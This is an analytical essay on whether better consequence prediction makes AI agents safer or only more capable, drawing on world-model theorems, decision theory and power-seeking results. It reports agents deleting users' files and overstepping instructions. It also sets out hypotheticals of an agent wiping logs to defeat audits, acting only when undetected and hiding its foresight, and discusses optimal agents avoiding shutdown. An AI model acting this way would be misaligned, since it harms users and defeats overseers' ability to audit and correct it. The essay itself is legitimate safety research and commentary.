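# Does Teaching AI Agents to Foresee Consequences Make Them Safer or Only More Capable?

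## What consequence prediction is and why its value for safety is disputed

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or operating a browser. Consequence prediction means estimating what will happen if the agent takes a given action, including effects nobody asked for. Researchers disagree about how much improving this ability helps safety. An agent that foresees damage can avoid it. But foresight is useful for almost any purpose, including harmful ones, so research meant to make agents careful may also make dangerous agents more effective.

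Suppose a company's server is nearly full and an engineer tells an agent to free some disk space. The agent finds a 300-gigabyte folder that nobody has opened for two months, deletes it and reports success. The folder held the only copy of records that another team needs for its quarterly accounts. An agent with better foresight could have worked out that the team would be unable to prepare its accounts without the folder, either from who owned it or from a script that reads it every three months. It could have cleared old temporary files instead, or asked before deleting the folder.

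Now suppose that someone has tampered with the agent, or that its training went wrong, so that it acts to delete those records and keep anyone from finding out. The same knowledge now helps it harm the other team. It can predict when the accounts script will next run, and therefore how long the loss will stay hidden. It can also predict that a deletion in the middle of a requested clean-up will look like an honest mistake, and that wiping the logs will leave auditors with nothing to trace. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of safeguards for agents that operate computers, gives log cleaning that makes later audits untraceable as an example of a delayed harm that a safeguard should foresee, but the same forecast would give a malicious agent a reason to clean the logs.

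The careless version resembles a real incident, while the malicious one is only an illustration. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a script to delete temporary files left behind by other agents. During a safety test of the script, Claude deleted Guillemot's entire 700-gigabyte data folder, along with a week's work.

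### World models, planning and objectives

A system's world model is the part that predicts consequences. In a lecture covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun defined it as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. Planning means choosing actions by comparing their predicted results against an objective.

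*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the standard mathematics. The environment's dynamics are a probability distribution p(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′, given the present state s and an action a. A world model of the kind LeCun describes is a learned approximation to this distribution. Each task g has a reward function r_g(s, a) that measures progress on it. The agent seeks the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total of r_g over all its steps. In model predictive control, a classical method, the agent uses the model to search for a good sequence of actions, carries out only the first, observes the result and searches again.

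The reward depends on the task g but the dynamics p do not, which matters for the dispute about safety. Zhu leaves the task out of the training data for dynamics prediction, on the assumption that, given the action, what happens next does not depend on what the agent was trying to achieve. A model of p trained for one purpose can therefore, in principle, be used for any other.

Suppose the agent on the full server has three options and correctly predicts the outcome of each. Clearing temporary files frees 40 gigabytes and harms nobody. Deleting the records frees 300 and breaks the accounts. Deleting the records and wiping the logs also frees 300 and breaks the accounts, but hides who did it. With the same predictions, the agent chooses differently depending on its reward. If the reward counts only gigabytes freed, the agent never chooses to clear the temporary files, however clearly it foresees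 the broken accounts. If the reward also subtracts a penalty worth more than 260 gigabytes for other people's lost work, it clears the temporary files. If the reward favours loss and concealment, it deletes the records and wipes the logs.

In this debate, a system's "objective" is whatever its choices tend to bring about, whether or not its makers intended it. It may therefore differ from both the reward that engineers wrote and the instruction that a user typed. A side effect is a change the agent causes outside its task, such as the broken accounts. Some side effects are permanent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists sending an email and deleting a file as examples of effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and calls for extra care with them.

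Most current agents do not run an explicit search through predicted futures, but a world model can also be implicit. Text is full of descriptions of what people did and what happened as a result, and Zhu argues that a model trained to continue such text gets practice at predicting consequences without anyone designing it for that purpose. Chen and colleagues use a language model as the world model in their safeguard. LeCun (2026) therefore overstates the case when he describes agents based on language models, in the slides for the same lecture, as mapping a state straight to an action with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". When a world model is implicit, it is harder to tell how much foresight an agent has, or to improve that foresight without changing anything else.

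### Three parts of judgment

People who want AI agents to have better judgment usually want more than better forecasts. Someone with good judgment, put in charge of the full server, would foresee the broken accounts, care about them, and let that change the decision. Only the first of these is prediction, and an agent can predict well without caring about what it foresees or letting that change its decision.

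Sometimes the prediction is wrong. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which the model GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. Most commonly, the model had tried to make a temporary folder by redefining the system variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and then deleted the real home directory. Sottiaux called it an "honest mistake". The model didn't foresee what its command would delete, and nothing in the account suggests that it gave the files too little weight.

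In one episode from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long computer tasks, an agent noted that about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing job. Predicting that the download would nearly fill the disk required only one subtraction. The agent may not have done it, but the more natural reading, which the paper also favours, is that the agent put finishing the visible task ahead of the state of the machine.

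Chen and colleagues make the same distinction in their design. They argue that predicting a risk takes more than predicting a state, because somebody has to supply a standard for which outcomes are acceptable. Their system uses written safety policies as that standard. They add that an agent may keep repeating a high-risk action even after the world model has predicted the risk, if nothing turns the prediction into guidance. In this prediction-to-action gap, a forecast does not change what the agent does, even if it is correct. They address the gap with a predictive guardrail, which forecasts the results of a proposed action and warns about it or blocks it before the agent carries it out.

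*AURA-Eval* (2026) tried to measure risk awareness separately from safe action in 20 models. It cut off the record of an agent's work at a risky decision, had the model write its next thought and next action, and scored the thought for awareness of the risk and the action for safety. It also paired scenarios that had the same underlying goal, one with a safe way to reach it and one without. The most advanced models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 per cent of cases when a safe way existed and in 27 to 40 per cent when none did. Poor foresight alone does not obviously explain a gap that size, but pressure to finish the task might. The comparison does not cleanly separate the two explanations, because an agent that foresees nothing will still sometimes take a safe route by chance when one exists.

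Outside the laboratory, it is even harder to tell whether a model failed to foresee harm or did not care about it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), a report on the testing of a new model, describes a researcher who asked an early version to end one evaluation job on a shared server. The model ended all similar jobs, for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. The warnings gave the model at least part of the forecast, so indifference is a possible explanation, but Anthropic does not draw that conclusion. It calls such behaviour reckless, but uses the word loosely, without meaning to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning.

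### The hope

The case for working on foresight starts with reckless agents like these, which do serious damage while pursuing a task, without seeking power or intending the damage. Companies already let agents delete files and change live systems. If agents' power to act grows faster than their ability to predict what their actions will do, accidents should become more common. The remedy would be to improve foresight faster than raw power, an instance of what people in the field call differential progress. LeCun told the Brown audience that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences is a very bad method and "might be dangerous", and promised in the slides that agents built around world models will be "controllable and safe". LeCun has a stake in this as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build such systems. But a world model alone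 does not make an agent safe, as the calculations about gigabytes show.

The record of damage gives better support for the hope. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied reports of agents harming users' files. Deletion occurred in 39 per cent of the reports, and 42 per cent involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. In 68 per cent of the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21 per cent, it recognised the harm and apologised. These figures suggest that many of the agents lacked foresight, though an agent that was indifferent to the harm would also have carried on. The reports also cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often agents do damage.

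Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues make a more ambitious version of this argument in *Imagining and building wise machines*. They argue that the shortcomings of AI systems, including unsafe actions, stem from a lack of wisdom, which they define as the ability to handle ambiguous, novel or uncertain problems. Much of wisdom is knowing the limits of one's knowledge and considering other perspectives. They propose wise AI as an alternative to the difficult project of aligning AI with specific human values.

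### The worry

Seth Herd, replying to that paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that this kind of wisdom helps an AI fulfil its own values and avoid mistakes by that standard, but does not determine what those values are. Herd also expected that getting language model agents to check their own thinking would be "a major source of capabilities improvements". Applied to consequence prediction, the worry has four steps, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

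1. Planning uses prediction. For a system that explicitly compares predicted outcomes this is true by definition. For one that has only learned to produce actions it is a real question, and theorems about whether a capable agent must contain a world model bear on it.
2. Better prediction improves planning for any objective. The evidence to look for is experimental: improve an agent's predictions, hold the rest of the system fixed, and measure how often it succeeds at tasks of different kinds.
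3. Deception and power-seeking are forms of planning. This is partly a point about concepts. To deceive someone is to choose words by their predicted effect on what that person believes, and to seek power is to acquire resources, access or influence because they help with many possible goals. Whether real systems come to do these things by planning is a matter for experiments on models and for recorded incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
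4. So work on foresight also advances dangerous abilities. This follows if the other three hold, but it leaves open by how much. Comparisons across many models can help, by showing whether scores on tests of judgment rise and fall with scores on everything else.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, where the claim about "any objective" is the easiest part to dispute. World models are partial, and Zhu stresses that they need to capture only what is relevant to their purpose. A model that predicts which programs depend on which files would help an agent avoid losing the accounts, and would help a saboteur too, but it would do little for an agent trying to talk an engineer out of an inspection. That agent needs theory of mind, the ability to model what people believe and want and so how they will react. If preventing accidents mostly takes the first kind of foresight, researchers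 could improve it without making agents much better at deception. If agents get all their foresight from one general model of the world, as language models seem to, the two kinds may be hard to separate.

### Three questions that run together

Someone could accept all four steps and still not know whether foresight is bad for safety. People in this debate tend to merge three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

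Foresight almost certainly makes an agent more capable in some settings, though how much is less clear. Whether it makes the agent more dangerous on balance depends on the agent's objective and on which failures are more common or more harmful. An agent that would never hide anything but deletes home directories by accident becomes safer as its predictions improve. Better predictions make an agent with a harmful objective more dangerous, because its mistakes had limited the harm it could do. Whether research on foresight should count as safety research depends on what would have happened without it. Developers already have a commercial reason to stop agents from deleting customers' files, so a project that addresses this problem can reduce harm and still add little to what developers would have done anyway.

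Researchers disagree about where to draw this boundary. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates misalignment, where an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, where the AI did not know that its outputs would lead to harm. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. One of the remedies it lists for mistakes is "improving AI capabilities". On that view, capability work can be a safety measure. However, Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause far fewer extreme disasters than misalignment, and they leave mistakes outside the scope of their paper.

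By contrast, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, study harm that agents do in response to harmless requests. They exclude errors that more capable agents would probably stop making, such as clicking Delete when the agent meant to click Save, because they want to focus on harms that general progress will not fix. To tell the two apart, they look for signs of a deliberate plan in the agent's written reasoning, which they admit is an imperfect guide.

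Deleting the accounts folder could count as either a mistake or a failure of alignment. If the agent took the folder for rubbish, Shah and colleagues would call the loss a mistake, and Jones and colleagues would probably leave it out of their study. If the agent's reasoning showed that it knew another team used the folder and read "free some disk space" as permission to delete it anyway, Jones and colleagues would count it as a failure of alignment with what the user wanted. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* has a nearly identical case, in which an assistant told to "clean up my desktop" deletes all the files. It lists the case under misaligned goals because the assistant misunderstood the task. The benefit of better foresight depends on what the agent already knew when it deleted the files, which cannot be determined from the missing folder alone.

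## What formal results say about the link between prediction and planning

Decision theory has a standard rule for choosing when outcomes are uncertain. For each action a available in state s, the agent multiplies the probability of every possible outcome s′ by the value of that outcome and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total:

choose the action a that maximizes Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′), summing over all outcomes s′.

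P is the prediction, and U, the utility function, is the objective in numerical form. Like the dynamics in Zhu's account, P can be used with any U.

Real systems may not keep probabilities and values separate. A trained network may map situations to actions without multiplying a probability by a value, and what it learns about the world depends partly on what its training rewarded. The rule also takes P as given, so it doesn't show how much an agent gains when P improves, or whether an agent could do well without P.

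### What better information is worth

In a three-page note of 1967, the British mathematician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent who can make a free observation before choosing never expects to do worse by making it, and expects to do better if some possible result would change the choice. Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence to probabilities based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

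In the proof, j indexes the agent's possible acts, k indexes the possible results of the observation, and f(j, k) is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is k. An agent that chooses without looking must pick one act for all results, so the best it can get is the maximum over j of the sum over k of f(j, k). An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, so it gets the sum over k of the maximum over j of f(j, k). The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because the agent that looks could always ignore the result and choose the same act it would have chosen without looking. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent that looks to a government that may set a different tax regime in each of fifty states. The government can do no worse than with a single national regime, since it could still impose that regime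 in every state.

The proof places no restrictions on the utility function U, so the theorem formally supports the claim that better prediction helps with any objective, with two qualifications. First, the gain is an expected one, calculated from the agent's own beliefs and values, so a particular observation can still mislead the agent. Second, an observation has no value to the agent if it would choose the same act whatever the result.

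### Two agents with perfect foresight

Better foresight can stop one agent from doing damage and lead another to do it, as an invented example shows. An agent finds a shared database locked. It can wait for permission, which is worth 6 to it, or bypass the lock and finish sooner, which is worth 10.

Agent A's objective counts damage to the data as a loss of 20. The bypass causes damage in half of cases, but A estimates the chance at only 10 per cent. It therefore scores bypassing at 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8, prefers that to the 6 it gets from waiting, and bypasses every time. It damages data half the time, and its true average is 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0. If A had perfect foresight, it would know in each case whether the bypass would do damage, and would wait whenever it would. Its average would rise to 8, and it would never damage the data.

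Agent B gives no weight to damage, though its bypass always causes some. It loses 20 if someone detects the bypass, which it correctly expects to happen half the time, so it scores bypassing at 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 and always waits. With perfect foresight, B knows when the bypass would go undetected, so it bypasses in those cases and waits in the rest. Its average score is also 8, but it now causes damage in half of all cases, up from none.

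The two agents end with equal scores by their own standards, although A started at 0 and B at 6. An outsider who saw only the final scores could not tell which agent had become safer. If a share q of all agents resemble B and the rest resemble A, perfect foresight changes the overall rate of damage from (1 − q)/2 to q/2, which is an improvement only if fewer than half resemble B.

Most of A's gain comes from correcting its belief about how often bypasses do damage, which doesn't require predicting individual cases. If A learned only that bypasses do damage half the time, it would score bypassing at 0 and always wait. Suppose it then gets forecasts of damage that are right 90 per cent of the time. After a forecast of "harmless", A puts the chance of damage at 10 per cent, scores the bypass at 8 and goes ahead.

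| Agent and what it knows | What it does | Its true average | Cases with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrongly believes the risk of damage is 10% | Always bypasses | 0 | 50% |
| A, knows the risk is 50% | Always waits | 6 | 0% |
| A, has forecasts of damage that are 90% accurate | Bypasses when the forecast is "harmless" | 7 | 5% |
| A, has perfect foresight | Bypasses when harmless | 8 | 0% |
| B, knows the risk of detection is 50% | Always waits | 6 | 0% |
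| B, has forecasts of detection that are 90% accurate | Bypasses when the forecast is "undetected" | 7 | 50% |
| B, has perfect foresight | Bypasses when undetected | 8 | 50% |

So damage does not fall steadily as A's forecasts improve, even though A cares about damage throughout. With a fairly good forecast, A takes risks it would have declined if it had known only the average.

The two agents also need different forecasts, because a forecast of damage would not change what B does and a forecast of detection would not change what A does. In practice the two kinds of forecast probably overlap. People notice serious damage more readily than slight damage, so an agent that forecasts damage well has part of what it needs to forecast detection.

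### When knowing more does not help

Good's theorem covers only free information, which for Ahmed and Salow means, among other things, that getting it takes no time and loses no opportunities. Forecasts take an AI agent computing time and delay its actions, and an overconfident agent will underrate their benefit. Under A's mistaken beliefs, perfect foresight would raise its average payoff from 8 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, a gain of 1.6. If each forecast reduced the payoff by 3, A would turn the forecasts down and go on damaging data in half of cases, although they would actually raise its average payoff by 8 before that reduction.

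Getting information can also make an option less valuable. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who can find out who the villain of a crime novel is before deciding whether to read it. Finding out takes no effort, but it ruins the book. This violates the assumption in Good's proof that an observation doesn't change the value of each act.

The exceptions that matter more for AI safety arise in games, where other players respond to what an agent knows. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, use the example of two firms that make the same product. Suppose, for illustration, that the price is 12 minus the total output and that production costs nothing. If the firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm, the follower, is going to see the other's output before choosing,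 the leader makes 6 units. The follower's best response is to make 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. The follower has more information than when both firms chose at once, but it earns 7 less. It would gain by promising to ignore what it sees, but the leader has no reason to believe the promise. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a player with cheap access to information does worse because the opponent switches to a safer strategy.

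*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes the general condition as requiring that the agent's actions not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that such examples compare the equilibria of two different games. When Neyman places both situations inside one larger game of incomplete information, a player cannot end up worse off if only that player's information improves. In the two-firm example, the follower loses because the leader knows what the follower will see.

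The same reasoning applies to agent B. Engineers who know that B can predict their audits may randomize them or cut off B's access to the database, and either response would leave B with 6 or less. B keeps its gain only if nobody knows how well it forecasts. An agent with B's objective would therefore have a reason to hide its foresight, which an agent with A's objective would usually lack.

### Whether a capable agent must contain a world model

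An agent might learn what to do in each situation without P, an approach researchers call model-free. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for something like this in 1991 because he thought the world is its own best model. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have learned a model if it can reach a wide enough range of long-term goals.

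The proof assumes a simplified world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. These goals can be combined into a fixed sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth, n. Goals can also be alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

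The agent is "goal-conditioned", meaning it takes in a goal and the history and returns an action. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

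The world model can be recovered by asking such an agent a series of either-or questions. The answers could be used to estimate, for example, how often restarting a server crashes another team's job.

1. The questioner offers the agent a choice of two goals. Both require it to restart the server n times, returning each time to the same starting state. It meets one goal if the job crashes at most r times, and the other if the job crashes more than r times.
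2. The agent cannot influence what happens after a restart, so the best it can do is commit itself to the likelier goal. The questions are built so that its choice of action gives away which goal it picked.
3. The questioner raises r from zero. At first a competent agent goes for "more than r", and at some point it switches to "at most r". For a perfect agent the switch comes at the median number of crashes, which is close to P times n.
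4. Dividing the switching point by n gives an estimate of P. Doing the same for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model.

If the true probability of a crash is 0.3 and there are ten restarts, "at most 2" has a 38 per cent chance of coming true and "at most 3" has a 65 per cent chance. A perfect agent therefore switches at 3, and the questioner can estimate the crash probability as 3/10 from the agent's choices, without watching the server.

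An imperfect agent switches near the median but not always at it. Writing P̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that the error stays within

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.37 at a depth of n = 5, which is too loose to be much use for estimating a probability, and about 0.11 at n = 51. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, has the same bound of 0.11 if it maintains that performance to a depth of 451.

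The paper reports a test of a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents were trained on recordings of random behaviour, and those with longer recordings could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the condition of the theorem. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This is encouraging for the method, but this small world has only 2,000 probabilities to recover, and nobody could list all the states of an office computer network.

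The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider these "myopic" agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. They construct one that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices reveal nothing about them. An agent choosing between two one-step fixes for a fault needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. The probabilities start to matter when it has to compare sequences of steps, and most of the work that companies want to give agents consists of such sequences.

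Older results that look similar prove less. Leonard Savage's decision theory lets an observer describe any agent with consistent enough preferences as if it were maximizing some utility under some beliefs, but those beliefs may have nothing to do with how the world works. People often cite Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem as proof that whatever controls a system must model it, but Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem could be a policy of taking the same action in every state.

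### From competence to foresight, but not back

The theorem shows that broad competence over long horizons requires a world model, but a system can have a world model without planning or acting, as a weather model does. Some researchers hope to build AI systems that likewise only predict and pursue no goals, and the theorem does not rule this out. An agent or a person with an accurate model and enough computation could work out good plans for any well-defined objective, but the model alone would not produce them. Experiments are needed to determine whether training agents to predict the next state makes them better at tasks.

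The theorem also does not show that an agent uses the model it contains. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that a policy encodes the model. An outsider who asked the agent enough questions could extract the probability that a restart will crash someone's job, even if the agent never uses that probability when deciding whether to restart anything. The theorem is therefore consistent with the failures described earlier, in which an agent proceeds despite a foreseeable harm, and it does not guarantee that more capable agents will avoid them.

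The most useful part of the result for safety may be that it does not require an agent to know about rare outcomes. Suppose a routine clean-up has a one in a thousand chance of wiping a database. At n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of about 0.0067, more than six times that probability, so a model that put the chance at zero would still satisfy it. To rule out such a model, the agent would have to be competent to a depth of more than 2,200. Ignoring the risk barely affects the agent's performance on ordinary goals, since it still succeeds 999 times in a thousand, but an agent that runs the clean-up a thousand times a day will wipe a database about once a day. The theorem does not predict that capable agents will miss rare disasters, but it allows for the possibility, so research on foresight could still contribute something that general progress might not.

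Several proposals for safe AI need an accurate model of the world to check an agent's plans against. Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could also be used to extract this model from the agent itself, and the model would be more accurate for more capable agents. But if the agent lacks knowledge of rare disasters, the extracted model will lack it too, and the check will approve plans that lead to those disasters.

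The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Deleting the only copy of a team's records breaks that assumption, because no sequence of actions restores them. The proof depends on returning to the same state and trying again, but an agent can't repeat an irreversible loss to learn how often it happens. The theorem as proved therefore does not cover irreversible side effects, which are the ones an agent most needs to foresee.

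Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, later removed two other assumptions by extending the theorem to agents that randomize their choices and to agents that cannot see the whole state. The proof for randomizing agents needs δ below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin over every either-or question would still do at least half as well as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser, at about 0.19 instead of 0.11 for depth 51, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 as before. Cifuentes also showed that far fewer goals are enough, since a questioner can recover the world model of an agent that doesn't randomize from goals with only two alternatives.

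The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require almost no navigation skill. Moving at random eventually reaches the right state, which is enough because nothing penalizes delay. The agent only has to reason at its first move, when it judges which of two events is more likely. The result might be false if delay were penalized.

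The theorem also requires that the goals concern the real state of the world. If they concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the world at all. Training often rewards agents for what a grader can see, such as a report that the files are intact, and the grader may not check the files. Such an agent is closer to the observation-only case, which the theorem does not cover.

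In a related result, Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which is a model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues point out that this is strictly more than an agent needs to pursue many goals in one fixed environment. Suppose two warning lights on a server always come on at the same instant because one triggers the other. An agent can predict both lights perfectly without knowing which triggers which. If an engineer then disconnects one of them, only an agent that knew the direction can predict what the other will do. An agent can therefore foresee consequences well in the system it learned on but fail to do so after someone changes that system. Companies often change their systems, so tests in an unchanging environment may overstate how well an agent will foresee consequences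 at work.

### What optimal plans have in common

The theorems so far concern P. One can also hold P fixed and ask what the best plans look like as U varies, which is how the worry about power-seeking became a piece of mathematics. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

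POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The reward function R assigns a number to every state, and V* is the most reward an agent could expect to collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite when the agent looks far ahead. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

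Turner and colleagues base their central argument on counting. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states: shut down, or running in any of three configurations. Give the four states four different rewards and consider every way of shuffling the rewards among them. Each state gets the highest reward in a quarter of the shuffles, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in three quarters of them. Turner and colleagues prove the general result for any environment in which one set of end states contains a copy of another, and conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. The best policy for most reward functions is therefore to stay alive, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

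The same counting can favour caution. In a room with a vase, the authors suggest, optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because an agent that breaks it can never return to the states in which it is whole. Keeping options open can therefore lead an agent to protect things that can't be mended, as well as to resist being switched off. But this protects the vase only if the agent's reward might depend on the vase, so an agent whose reward depends only on gigabytes has no such reason to spare a folder.

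The theorem implicitly assumes perfect foresight. An optimal policy is optimal for the environment's true transition probabilities, so it behaves as if the agent knew exactly what each action leads to, including which actions lead to being switched off. Real agents know less, but if they get better at predicting and use their predictions to plan, they move closer to the theorem's conditions. This is a reason to worry about foresight even in an agent that nobody meant to be ambitious.

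Turner and colleagues list several limits on how far their theorem applies to real agents. They prove their results for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent sees in full, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and rarely see everything. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) partly addresses this by extending the result to policies that fall short of optimal by a bounded amount. The shutdown result also concerns where an agent ends up, and in some environments gaining power along the way is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power takes it away from others, since a program that keeps itself running has more options than one that stops but has not necessarily disempowered anyone.

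The harder objection is to the word "most". In the theorem it means most of the ways of shuffling rewards among states, with every shuffle counting equally. Developers don't choose reward functions at random. They choose tasks, train on human writing and reward behaviour they like, and they can reward an agent for accepting shutdown. Turner and colleagues concede that people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. These choices could make the tendency the theorem describes weaker or stronger than the count of shuffles suggests. It could be stronger, for example, when a company asks an agent to increase its revenue, because money and access are unusually useful for that objective. Counting possible objectives cannot settle which is true of a particular system, so one has to look at what its training produced.

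The theorems do not combine into one argument in which broad competence requires a world model, a world model makes near-optimal plans possible, and optimal plans tend to involve seeking power. An agent need not plan with the world model that Richens and colleagues find in its policy. The theorems also apply to different worlds. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can return to any state from any other, which rules out permanent shutdown, whereas Turner and colleagues get their result about shutdown from a state that the agent can never leave.

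## The argument over understanding the world without pursuing goals

A weather model predicts without planning, but it covers only the weather. It is less clear whether an AI could understand science, computers and people better than human experts do and still pursue no goals. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about this in a long written conversation in September 2021. If an AI can have that kind of understanding without pursuing goals, researchers could improve its foresight without making it a more effective agent. Otherwise, work on foresight will tend to produce better planners, whatever the researchers intend.

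### What Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Ngo thought people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. Ngo used "agency" to mean, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. Humans have both understanding and agency, which Ngo attributed to how they evolved. Their ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and benefited from power within the tribe, while evolution did very little to adapt their brains for science. An AI that learns by predicting data or proving theorems gets no such training in seeking power.

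Agency also requires particular skills, which training does not necessarily teach. Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days. It might become very good at finding patterns in the results, but forget what it was doing if someone ran it for a month, because its training hadn't taught it to remember for that long. Ngo saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for this view because it could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little agency.

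Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns and that original science would take something deeper. Solving a hard problem means searching through possibilities, working out what each would lead to and scoring the results. A mathematician does this when choosing which smaller theorem to prove on the way to a larger one. Evolution never selected for building nuclear reactors, but the brains it shaped for chipping flint axes and outwitting rivals could also build them. An AI trained on intellectual problems could likewise acquire general machinery that also works for taking power.

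Yudkowsky compared such an AI to one that has only ever driven red cars. It has never needed to drive a blue car, but it has nearly everything it would need to do so. Engineers could in principle build a driver that fails on blue cars, but the first red-car driver that training produces will probably handle both. The comparison explains Yudkowsky's position but does little to support it, because colour makes no difference to driving, and the dispute is over whether the step from understanding to goal-seeking is equally small.

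Yudkowsky conceded that some kinds of understanding are safer than others. An AI that only interprets observations it had no part in causing, such as data from a particle collider that it neither built nor ran, would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". Yudkowsky called this a real structural step down in danger. To plan an experiment, an AI has to search for a set-up whose results would tell rival hypotheses apart. In the terms of Good's theorem, it works out in advance what each observation would be worth and acts to obtain the best one, instead of taking whatever observation it gets. Yudkowsky doubted that the safer kind of AI could do anything powerful enough to stop other people from building dangerous AI. An AI could fall short of that very demanding standard and still be useful for forecasting floods or checking an agent's plans.

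Yudkowsky's example of a cat suggests a way to tell a system that only understands the world from one that pursues goals. A cat's visual cortex recognises a mouse, and the cat as a whole catches it. Yudkowsky said that if the visual cortex does not change when the cat fails to catch a mouse, then to that extent it is not part of the goal-seeking loop. For an AI, the test is whether the results of acting on its predictions ever change the part that makes them.

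### How developers train current agents

A language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text. Its predictions can't change that text, so at this stage it gets no feedback on what its outputs cause in the world. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high reward. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post written after OpenAI had begun using the method to train its reasoning models, argues that rewarding answers people like mostly steers abilities the model already has, while rewarding solutions to hard problems encourages planning ahead, because planning helps to solve them.

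One commenter objected that the reward was for correct answers, not for achieving things in the world. That fairly describes training on mathematics, but it fits less well when developers reward an agent for getting a computer into the right state. Another commenter preferred a weaker text model that reasons at length in readable words to a stronger one that reasons internally, because people can oversee the weaker one more easily. That may be true, but the same commenter agreed that the models trained this way are more capable and more agentic.

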